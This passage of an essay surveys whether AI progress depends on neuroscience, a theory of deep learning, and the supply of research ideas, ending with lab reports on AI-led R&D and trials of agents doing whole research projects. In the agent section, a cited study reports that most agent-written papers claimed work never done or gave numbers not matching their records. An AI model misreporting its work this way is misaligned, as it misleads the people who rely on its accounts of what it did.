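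Recordings from people fit backpropagation less well. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at photographs. They ran the same photographs through artificial networks and tested whether the networks' backpropagated error signals could predict the brain activity. The error signals predicted it to some extent, mainly in higher visual areas and at later times, even after the researchers accounted for the networks' ordinary forward activity.

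But the timing of the signals did not fit backpropagation, which starts at a network's last layer and works back. Signals matching the last layer should have peaked first in the brain, but the signals for all layers peaked at about the same time. The recordings had one reading every 33 milliseconds, which was frequent enough to show the forward sequence, so they would probably also have shown a backward sequence of similar speed. Still, the participants were only looking at pictures, and their brains may have been learning little, or learning something different from what the networks learned.

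Backpropagation and prospective configuration may be more similar than they seem. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model in which the strength of error signals' effect on neurons' activity can be adjusted. When the effect is weak, the model learns by something like backpropagation, and when it is strong, activity moves most of the way to its target before connections change. Song and colleagues make a similar point about their own networks. Neuroscientists could therefore learn a good deal by measuring how much an unexpected outcome shifts cortical activity before connections change.

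The answer also affects how much AI could gain. O'Reilly thinks the cortex approximates backpropagation, and he notes that no other method has replaced it in leading AI systems. If he is right, developers already use a more exact version of the brain's method, and the brain's advantages must come from something else. If Song and colleagues are right, developers are using an inferior method, and a better one could reduce forgetting and improve sample efficiency.

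### Maps of the brain's wiring

Another approach is to map the connections in all or part of a brain and see what they do. Such a map is called a connectome. To make one, researchers slice the tissue extremely thinly, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The map covers more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections.

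*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) turned this map into a simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses its charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. A neuron's effect on another depends on how many connections link them and whether the first neuron's chemical messenger excites or inhibits. The researchers had to choose only one number themselves, the strength of a single connection. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

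They then predicted which of 106 types of neuron would make a real fly extend its proboscis, and checked by activating each type with light. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no effect would have been right 87% of the time. The better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would trigger extension did so, although it missed four others.

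Some of the model's mistakes point to what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has nothing to inhibit. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. One of the cell types it got wrong appears to depend on small proteins that neurons use as messengers, which the map doesn't record.

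In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons, wired according to a map of the fly's motion-detecting system. The map fixed 1.5 million connections but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how fast each type of neuron responds. The researchers set these numbers by training the network with backpropagation to detect motion in videos.

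The network's training included no recordings from flies, yet it predicted the results of 26 earlier studies well. Its best versions, taken together, correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. When the wiring was correct but the unknown numbers were set at random, the predictions about light and dark were still good, but those about the direction of motion were poor. A wiring map is evidently much more useful when we already know what the circuit is for. This seriously limits how much a map could help explain how people reason, because nobody can specify reasoning as precisely as motion detection.

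Maps also differ between animals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the new fly map with an earlier, partial one. Strong connections were mostly the same, but the number of contacts between particular neurons varied a surprising amount, even within one animal. A single map is also hard to interpret. Some analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly, which suggests that signals can spread everywhere. But calculations in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggest that activity mostly stays within small, separate circuits. Researchers will have to stimulate real neurons to find out how far signals spread.

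The main limitation of a connectome is that it captures a single moment. It shows the results of learning but not the rule that changes the connections, which is what AI developers would most like to know. Recording neurons' activity before mapping them helps a little. For the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of its cortex, which contains about 500 million connections. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the main results in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses the same data to link what each neuron responds to with its shape and position.

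A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is over a million times larger. The MICrONS program cost around $100 million, though that money also paid for other research. Even if mapping became a hundred times cheaper, at $1 million per cubic millimetre, mapping a mouse brain would cost about half a billion dollars and a human brain more than a trillion. According to a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, mapping a mouse brain would cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade.

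Past progress gives an equally rough estimate of how long mapping a human brain would take. Researchers published the first nearly complete connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The fly's connectome, which has over 400 times as many neurons, took another 38 years, so the largest number of neurons mapped doubled about every four and a third years. At that rate, a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would be finished early in the next century. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and automatic tracing is improving quickly, but Kurzweil's plan to reach human-level AI by scanning a brain looks much slower than the route developers took.

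### Objectives that evolution supplied

The brain's efficiency may depend more on the objectives evolution gave it than on how it learns. In 2016 the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and his colleagues Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain trains itself on many objectives, which vary between brain areas and change as a child grows. A language model, by comparison, spends most of its training on one objective, predicting the next token.

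Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has developed a related proposal in more detail. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and makes up well over 90% of the brain's volume, starts out knowing almost nothing about the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for hunger, pain, fear, social contact and much else, and supplies the signals that train the learning part.

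Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble a face. A crude detector for two dark patches above a third could be enough to produce this preference. The preference keeps the baby looking at people, so the cortex receives many examples of faces and can learn to recognize particular ones and read their expressions, which the crude detector can't do. The genome needs to encode only the detector. If each innate mechanism like this took a thousand bytes, ten thousand of them would take ten million bytes, which is within Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's design information for the brain.

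This would help explain how a child can learn so much from so few words, since evolution could have equipped the child to attend to useful things. It explains less about school subjects, because a reward for correct algebra would not have helped our ancestors. The proposal therefore doesn't answer Sutskever's point that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly. Byrnes could reply that curiosity and the wish to impress other people work for any subject, but general drives like these make a person practice more without obviously making each hour of practice more effective.

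Developers could test the proposal by training identical networks on the same limited video and speech, giving some a set of objectives modelled on those of infants, some an equal number of arbitrary objectives, and some only prediction. If the infant-like objectives greatly reduced the data needed to learn words or handle objects, the proposal would look strong. A gain of a few percent would suggest that the brain's efficiency comes mostly from something else. In animals, researchers could switch off one innate signal early in life and see whether the skill it supposedly trains fails to develop while other learning continues normally.

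Such experiments need a list of the brain's innate signals, and nobody has a complete one. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem would be a far smaller job than mapping the whole brain, so their connectome may be the most useful one for AI per dollar. The proposal currently rests more on anatomy and plausibility than on any demonstrated gain.

### Does AI have to wait for neuroscience?

Zador and colleagues, who include LeCun and his fellow deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that AI needs new ideas from the brain. They propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. They expect abilities like this to be most of the work of building human-level AI, because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought appeared very recently.

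AI has so far developed in roughly the opposite order, with abstract reasoning ahead of physical skills. Language models solved research-level mathematics problems while robots still struggled to pick up boxes, and neuroscience contributed little to that progress. This counts against the idea that abstract reasoning has to be built on an animal's physical skills, but it leaves open the more modest claim that robots could learn a lot from animals, which still handle an unfamiliar world far better than machines do.

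Energy efficiency is another reason to study brains. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that training GPT-3 used more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 2.5 megawatt-hours in its first 14 years, so training GPT-3 took at least 400 times as much energy. This comparison exaggerates AI's practical disadvantage, however, because developers can copy a trained model for millions of users but can't copy a brain.

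Even a correct finding about the brain can take a long time to become useful. More than 50 years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings and AlexNet, which also needed large collections of photographs and fast chips. Engineers have since replaced convolutional networks with transformers in many vision systems, including the one that Raugel and colleagues mainly studied. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) calls the brain the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, but adds that it isn't necessarily the upper limit. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but engineers may find another way to achieve it first.

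Ideas and tools now seem to travel mainly from AI to neuroscience. Researchers use neural networks to trace the neurons in connectomes, and they used backpropagation to estimate the unknown numbers in a model of the fly's visual system. Harnett's group looked for neuron-specific teaching signals because artificial networks depend on them. Better AI will probably speed up this work by tracing neurons with fewer mistakes and suggesting experiments that would best distinguish between two theories. But it can't do much to make animals learn or grow faster. A mouse takes about a week to learn Harnett's task, and a study of how innate signals shape development has to wait for the animal to grow up.

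## What a theory of neural networks could contribute

Artificial neural networks are far easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every weight at every step of training, then change one setting and train the network again. Nobody can fully explain why these networks work as well as they do, and developers have mostly built them without an explanation. A good theory might let developers calculate some of what they now learn from expensive training runs.

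### Why networks that can memorize still generalize

The best-known puzzle is why networks with more weights than training examples can still do well on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 small photographs from ten categories, but gave every photograph a random label, so a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks learned all the random labels and did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained with the correct labels, one of these networks, which had about 1.6 million weights, also fit every training example, but it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly.

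Classical learning theory limits the gap between a model's error on training examples and its error on new ones by counting the functions the model could represent. With M functions and n examples, the gap is almost certainly no larger than about

√(ln M / 2n)

If each of the 1.6 million weights takes up 32 bits, M is about 2 to the power of 51 million, and the formula gives 19. This means the error rate on new photographs is at most 1,900 percentage points higher than on the training photographs, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100 points anyway. A better formula of the same kind wouldn't help, because any limit that depends only on the network must also hold for random labels, where the gap is 90 points. The explanation has to involve the real data and how training uses it.

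Classical theory also predicts that beyond a certain size, extra weights make a model worse on new examples. Many models do get worse as they approach the size at which they can just fit every training example, but they improve again beyond it. Researchers call this double descent. It happens even in linear regression, where theorists can calculate it exactly. Suppose there are 100 examples with random inputs and noisy answers, and the program chooses the solution with the smallest weights whenever several fit equally well.

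| Number of weights | Error due to noise (noise variance = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, few solutions fit the data, and they need enormous weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 weights, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise so thinly that it does little harm. Larger models aren't always better, though, because they can also spread the real pattern too thinly, an error the table leaves out. Kim and colleagues' language models, for example, got worse beyond a certain size until the researchers increased the weight decay. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) says work on double descent has produced important insights, but thinks turning them into practical guidance would take a major advance.

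### The case for a mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory is already emerging and that it will resemble mechanics in physics. Researchers know the exact equations of training, but they can't follow billions of interacting weights. Physicists can't calculate the path of every swirl in turbulent water either, but they can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single number. They calculate it from the water's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's width. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar quantities for neural networks.

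The paper's evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, simple laws such as scaling laws, and behavior that recurs in very different systems. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The evidence that different networks represent the world alike is less secure, because it depends on how researchers measure similarity. Several co-authors did some of the work the paper cites, so it isn't an independent judgment of the field.

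One of the solvable cases shows how learning can be sudden even when nothing in the training changes suddenly. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, both starting near zero, and the network should learn a pattern of strength s. If a is the product of the weights, training changes it at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The rate is tiny while a is tiny, because each weight acts only through the other. If a starts at 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 after about 1.0 units of time, and half of a pattern of strength 1 after 3.5. The weaker pattern stays near zero for most of that time, then rises from 10% to 90% of its full strength between 2.4 and 4.6. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the general case for networks with many layers but no nonlinear units, and found that these networks learn the strongest patterns first, one after another.

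### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can also solve some networks with nonlinear units by letting the number of units in each layer go to infinity. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that in one version of this limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network's output is practically a linear function of the changes. If the network makes an error e on example x′, a training step with learning rate η changes its answer to another example x by

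η · K(x, x′) · e

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the answers to x and x′ depend on the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 2 and a kernel value of 0.5, the answer to x moves by 0.1. In this limit K never changes, so theorists can work out the whole course of training and how well the network will do on new examples.

A real network learns which examples to treat as similar, so two photographs of the same dog from different angles end up with similar representations inside it. This is called feature learning, and it doesn't happen in Jacot's limit because K never changes. Simon and colleagues report that the theory therefore tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs.

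Whether a wide network learns features depends on how strongly its last layer scales down the signal. Suppose 10,000 units feed the output and training has to change the output by 1. If the network divides the sum of their signals by 100, the square root of their number, each unit has to change by only 0.01. If it divides by 10,000, each unit has to change by 1, which is enough to alter what it represents. The same thing happens in small networks. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on its output, its units grew and lined up with those three. With a multiplier 300 times larger, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

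### The edge of stability

Theorists have also made progress in explaining how weights change during training. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½sw², where w is the distance from the minimum and s, the sharpness, measures how strongly the loss curves. A training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, so the weight moves away from the minimum if s is greater than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, that threshold is 20. A sharpness of 19 multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer each time, while a sharpness of 21 multiplies w by −1.1, so the jumps grow.

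In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the examples at once, the sharpness in the steepest direction rose to this boundary, 2/η, and hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the long run. They called this the edge of stability. Later work explained why training doesn't diverge. Real valleys aren't perfectly regular, and when the weights bounce between the walls, the bouncing pushes them towards a flatter part of the valley, where they settle until the sharpness rises again. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues modelled the average path of the weights as ordinary smooth training with a penalty on curvature, and the model's predictions closely matched real networks.

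Nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in networks without nonlinear units. Developers also train large models on batches of examples rather than on the whole dataset at once, and the theory of batch training is less complete.

### Where scaling exponents come from

For forecasting, the most useful thing to explain would be the exponent in a scaling law. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues related it to the number of independent ways in which the data vary, or their dimension d. If D examples fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the distance between neighbors shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice the examples in one dimension and about a thousand times as many in ten. If a network fills the gaps with straight pieces, its error between examples grows with the square of the distance, and its squared error with the fourth power, so the loss falls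 roughly as

D^(−4/d)

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for data, about 0.28, would then imply that text has about 14 dimensions. That seems low for language, and the figure tests the theory only if somebody can measure the dimension separately. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model instead derives the exponent from how often each skill is useful, and other theories derive it from the way networks pack many concepts into few units.

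LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text have different scaling exponents, so the exponents depend on the model's design as well as the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict exponents in realistic settings.

### Tuning a large model by tuning a small one

The clearest practical success of theory is a method for choosing training settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Bad settings can ruin a run, and developers can't afford to try many settings on their largest models. But the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) found that widening a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer changed the best learning rate about tenfold.

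They explain the problem with a network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. Each unit has an incoming weight u, which starts at about 1 in size, and an outgoing weight v, which starts at about 1/√n. After one step with a learning rate of 1 and an error signal θ, the output for an input of 1 has changed by about

θ · (sum of u²) + θ · (sum of v²)

The first sum is about n and the second is about 1. The output therefore changes by about 100θ in a network with 100 units and by about 10,000θ in a network with 10,000 units, so a learning rate that suits the small network makes training diverge in the large one.

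Their remedy, the maximal update parametrization, or μP, instead starts v at about 1/n, divides v's learning rate by n and multiplies u's by n. The change is then about θ + θ = 2θ at every width. A single lower learning rate for the whole network would also prevent the blow-up, but some layers would then hardly learn, including the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

To test the method on a language model, Yang and colleagues tried out settings on a model with 40 million weights and copied the best ones to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search added 7% to the compute needed for the large model's initial training. Without the method, nobody would have done this search, because a hundred trials on the large model would have taken as much compute as a hundred full training runs. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with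 13 billion weights, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The researchers also retrained the 6.7-billion model with its original settings, and its loss was 2.03, against 1.98 for the tuned model. But they later found that the two models used different versions of attention. The tuned model had also kept failing during training until they switched it to higher numerical precision, which the other model didn't use.

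Developers adopted the approach anyway. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of several open models, including Falcon, have used variants of it. For Llama 4, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which may be similar, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the μP paper. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that extensive later tests confirmed that the method works, but also found it sensitive to a model's design.

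### Right for the wrong reasons?

μP seems to work partly for reasons outside its theory, which assumes that adjustments to the weights line up closely with a layer's inputs and so have a larger effect in wider layers. Kosson and colleagues found that in language models this holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps the adjustments in proportion. The μP rules mostly make the start of training gentler, and they got much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually.

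For a transformer, μP makes four changes to the standard method. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of these changes and found that one, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, gave nearly all of the benefit.

Larger experiments are less favorable to μP. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. A learning rate from a formula fitted to smaller runs worked better than the one from μP. After a final phase of training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% on a set of English exam questions with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP. They think newer designs have already solved the problem, because a normalization step inside the attention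 mechanism keeps the numbers from growing out of control. When they left this step out of the calculation, the uncontrolled growth returned. They also saw no real benefit from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate, which appears to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result unless the difference in design explains it.

Researchers are still working out the mathematics behind μP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a 2026 paper with the first formal proof that settings transfer across widths, and that proof covers only networks without nonlinear units. Each new design may also need its own derivation. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that language models had already used for years. Even so, a theory with false assumptions can be valuable if it directs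 researchers to the right question. μP did this by leading them to ask how the adjustments in each layer should change as a model grows.

### Did theory or practice come first?

Theory has already helped researchers choose starting weights. If a unit adds up 1,000 random signals of size 1, the sum is about √1,000, or 32, in size. After ten such layers, the signal would be 10¹⁵ times too large. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues published the remedy, which is to divide the starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues corrected the calculation for units that output zero whenever their input is negative. These units halve the average squared signal at each layer, so without a correction it would be about a billion times too small after 30 layers. The correction let He and colleagues train a 30-layer network that otherwise wouldn't learn.

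In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales each unit's signals during training, and matched a leading image network's accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. They thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 other researchers deliberately made those distributions unstable again, and the networks trained about as well as before, which suggests that batch normalization works for some other reason.

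The largest gains in language modelling owe even less to theory. The transformer and reasoning models both came mainly from engineering and experiment. Nguyen gives two reasons why AI can advance this way. First, developers can train systems directly on the scores they want to improve, whereas ethics and cost rule out such trial and error in medicine. Second, when a method keeps improving with more compute and data, its users have less need to understand why, because they can buy more chips instead of designing a better algorithm.

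Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that decades of theory have produced little by arguing that researchers have only recently had large, successful networks to measure. They also argue that even if language models are too complicated to explain as a whole, a theory of one part can be useful, as with μP. They count simple measured laws as part of the science. On that view, theory has contributed more than Nguyen's account suggests, because Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to model sizes came from such a law.

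They respond less convincingly to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect human scientists who use AI to make the breakthroughs. But this field needs mathematics and cheap computer experiments, which suit AI systems well, so it may be among the first sciences in which people contribute little.

### What a mature theory would allow

A mature theory would help most with ideas that look bad in small tests. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the standard one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who tested it only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject it, even though it would match the standard design at about 10²² FLOP and be 2.5 times as efficient at 10²⁶.

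A careful developer today would train both designs at several sizes and extrapolate, but small errors in the exponents become large errors at full scale. With a theory that derived the exponents from the design and the data, developers could identify the better design without the large run. Predicting exponents is one of ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within a decade. Another is explaining why optimizers such as Adam and Muon work better than plain gradient descent on large language models. Without an explanation, developers can find a better optimizer only by trial and error.

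Forecasting a planned model's abilities is harder, because it requires a theory of networks and also knowledge of which skills a model will learn from its training text and how often each one is useful. Under the quantization model, if a skill is useful once in every billion tokens and takes 1,000 examples to learn, it should appear after about a trillion tokens. A developer who knew this could write a few thousand examples to get the skill much sooner, or remove the examples if the skill were dangerous. But nobody can list these skills or count how often each is useful, and researchers don't yet agree on how to define the features that a network learns. Simon and colleagues include both the structure of natural data and the definition of features among their open problems.

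Some of these forecasts may have to be probabilities. Otherwise identical small models can develop different abilities by chance alone, and a developer can't use a theory that predicts averages to determine which kind of model a single expensive run will produce.

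## Whether breakthroughs can be produced on demand

Developers can buy more chips when they want more compute, but they can only pursue new ideas indirectly, by paying for researchers, compute for experiments, work on several approaches at once and, increasingly, AI systems that do some of the research. Kurzweil assumed that enough effort would produce a breakthrough whenever an old method reached its limit. Whether he was right depends on how the supply of ideas responds to these inputs.

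### Research effort and research productivity

Economists often use a simple accounting rule for growth:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising across a range of industries while research productivity fell sharply. Keeping chip density doubling on the schedule of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher adds less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Something like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake therefore exists in chip-making, but companies overcame it for decades by hiring more researchers.

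In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why a constant growth rate should be the benchmark for research productivity. Researchers have become far more productive if their output is measured in transistors added. But anyone who extends an exponential curve needs to know how much effort the next doubling will take, and the effort per doubling has risen.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the economist Charles Jones's 1995 version of this model to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given ability halves, and let R be research effort. The improvement in a year is proportional to

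R^λ · A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. If both exponents are 1, a developer whose efficiency has risen tenfold needs ten times the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which puts the ratio λ/β at about 1. On these figures, steady progress requires research effort to keep growing. If efficiency were tripling every year and research effort then stayed constant, with both exponents at 1, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold.

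Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 1.2 million after five years, so hiring can't sustain the trend for long.

The model also counts refinements and breakthroughs together, and it treats ten researchers working on one idea as equal to ten working on different ideas.

### Whether success narrows the search

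A breakthrough can be much more likely when research groups try different ideas. If a hundred groups each try a different idea with a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 1% if they all try the same idea and it works either for all of them or for none.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research is converging in this way. They analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a yearly Gini coefficient, which is zero if all keywords appear in the same number of papers and approaches one if a few keywords dominate. The coefficient was roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, AI's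 share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Across the whole dataset, researchers changed subfield about 919,000 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas, treating each noun as an idea. A noun counts as active once at least ten papers use it in each of two successive years, and as dead after it fails that test for three years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas followed an S-curve with a higher ceiling but later fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. In the current wave of large language models, the trend has begun to bend downward before reaching the new ceiling.

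Nouns are a crude proxy for ideas. The method can miss new meanings of old words, such as "attention", "agent" and "transformer", which were in ordinary use long before they named parts of AI systems. It would also count a new product's name as an idea. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with noun phrases, which answers part of this objection because a new idea is sometimes named by combining old words, as in "reasoning model".

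The latest decline is the least reliable part of the result. A noun counts as stable in a given year only if ten papers also use it in the following year. The data end in December 2025, so no noun can qualify in 2025, and any papers the database hadn't yet indexed would lower the figure for 2024 too. The curve could therefore bend down at the end even if researchers had as many ideas as ever. Lu and colleagues say the period after 2022 is too short for a definite claim. Published papers also leave out work that the leading laboratories keep secret.

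There is better evidence that research attention has narrowed since 2017, but the narrowing may be harmless. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on a method that works, and AI capabilities improved faster after 2024, when attention was already highly concentrated. The harm that Lu and colleagues fear would come later, when the field needs to replace its present methods. For decades before AlexNet, only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks. If everyone had converged on the most popular methods of 1990, there might have been nobody left to develop neural networks.

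Lu and colleagues think some current policies could make this worse. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more papers. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, this rule caused accepted papers to cluster around those five scientists' tastes. They chose the simulation's settings by hand, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

### What the laboratories report

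AI systems could supply research effort that laboratories can't hire. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, and it published other measures of the pace of AI development along with that figure (Campbell, 2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It was at least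 a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic used its own model as the judge, which is an obvious weakness. The figure also doesn't measure how much the tasks mattered. Claude could lead a growing share of the work while people still made the few decisions that determine whether a project succeeds.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

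METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a partial outside check, conducted over eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR based its acceleration figure of 1.9 on how fast scores have grown on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. Growth in training compute had not sped up. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share highly uncertain, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also warned that the index favors tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

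Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They could be right even though the company's overall pace increased much less. If AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

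### Agents that tried to do a whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could carry out an entire research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyzes tables have changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and separate credits for GPUs. The original authors, who had spent months on those questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

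They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Engineering wasn't the problem, because the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

The problems began when those hypotheses seemed to fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

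Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Two papers from October 2026 report very different results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished direction for following up an existing paper and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The topics ranged from plasma physics to machine learning for science. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Requiring a paper to meet every condition could hide gradual improvement, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, most often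 because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that didn't match its records.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that Station, a system in which many agents choose their own research directions without central coordination, rediscovered known findings and made new ones on open-ended tasks. Its developers added mechanisms that encourage agents to keep exploring and to reassess their work, both of which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. The claim is the developers' own, but they released the agents' full dialogues, so other scientists can check it.

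### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any further growth in staff or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability per unit of efficiency) > 1

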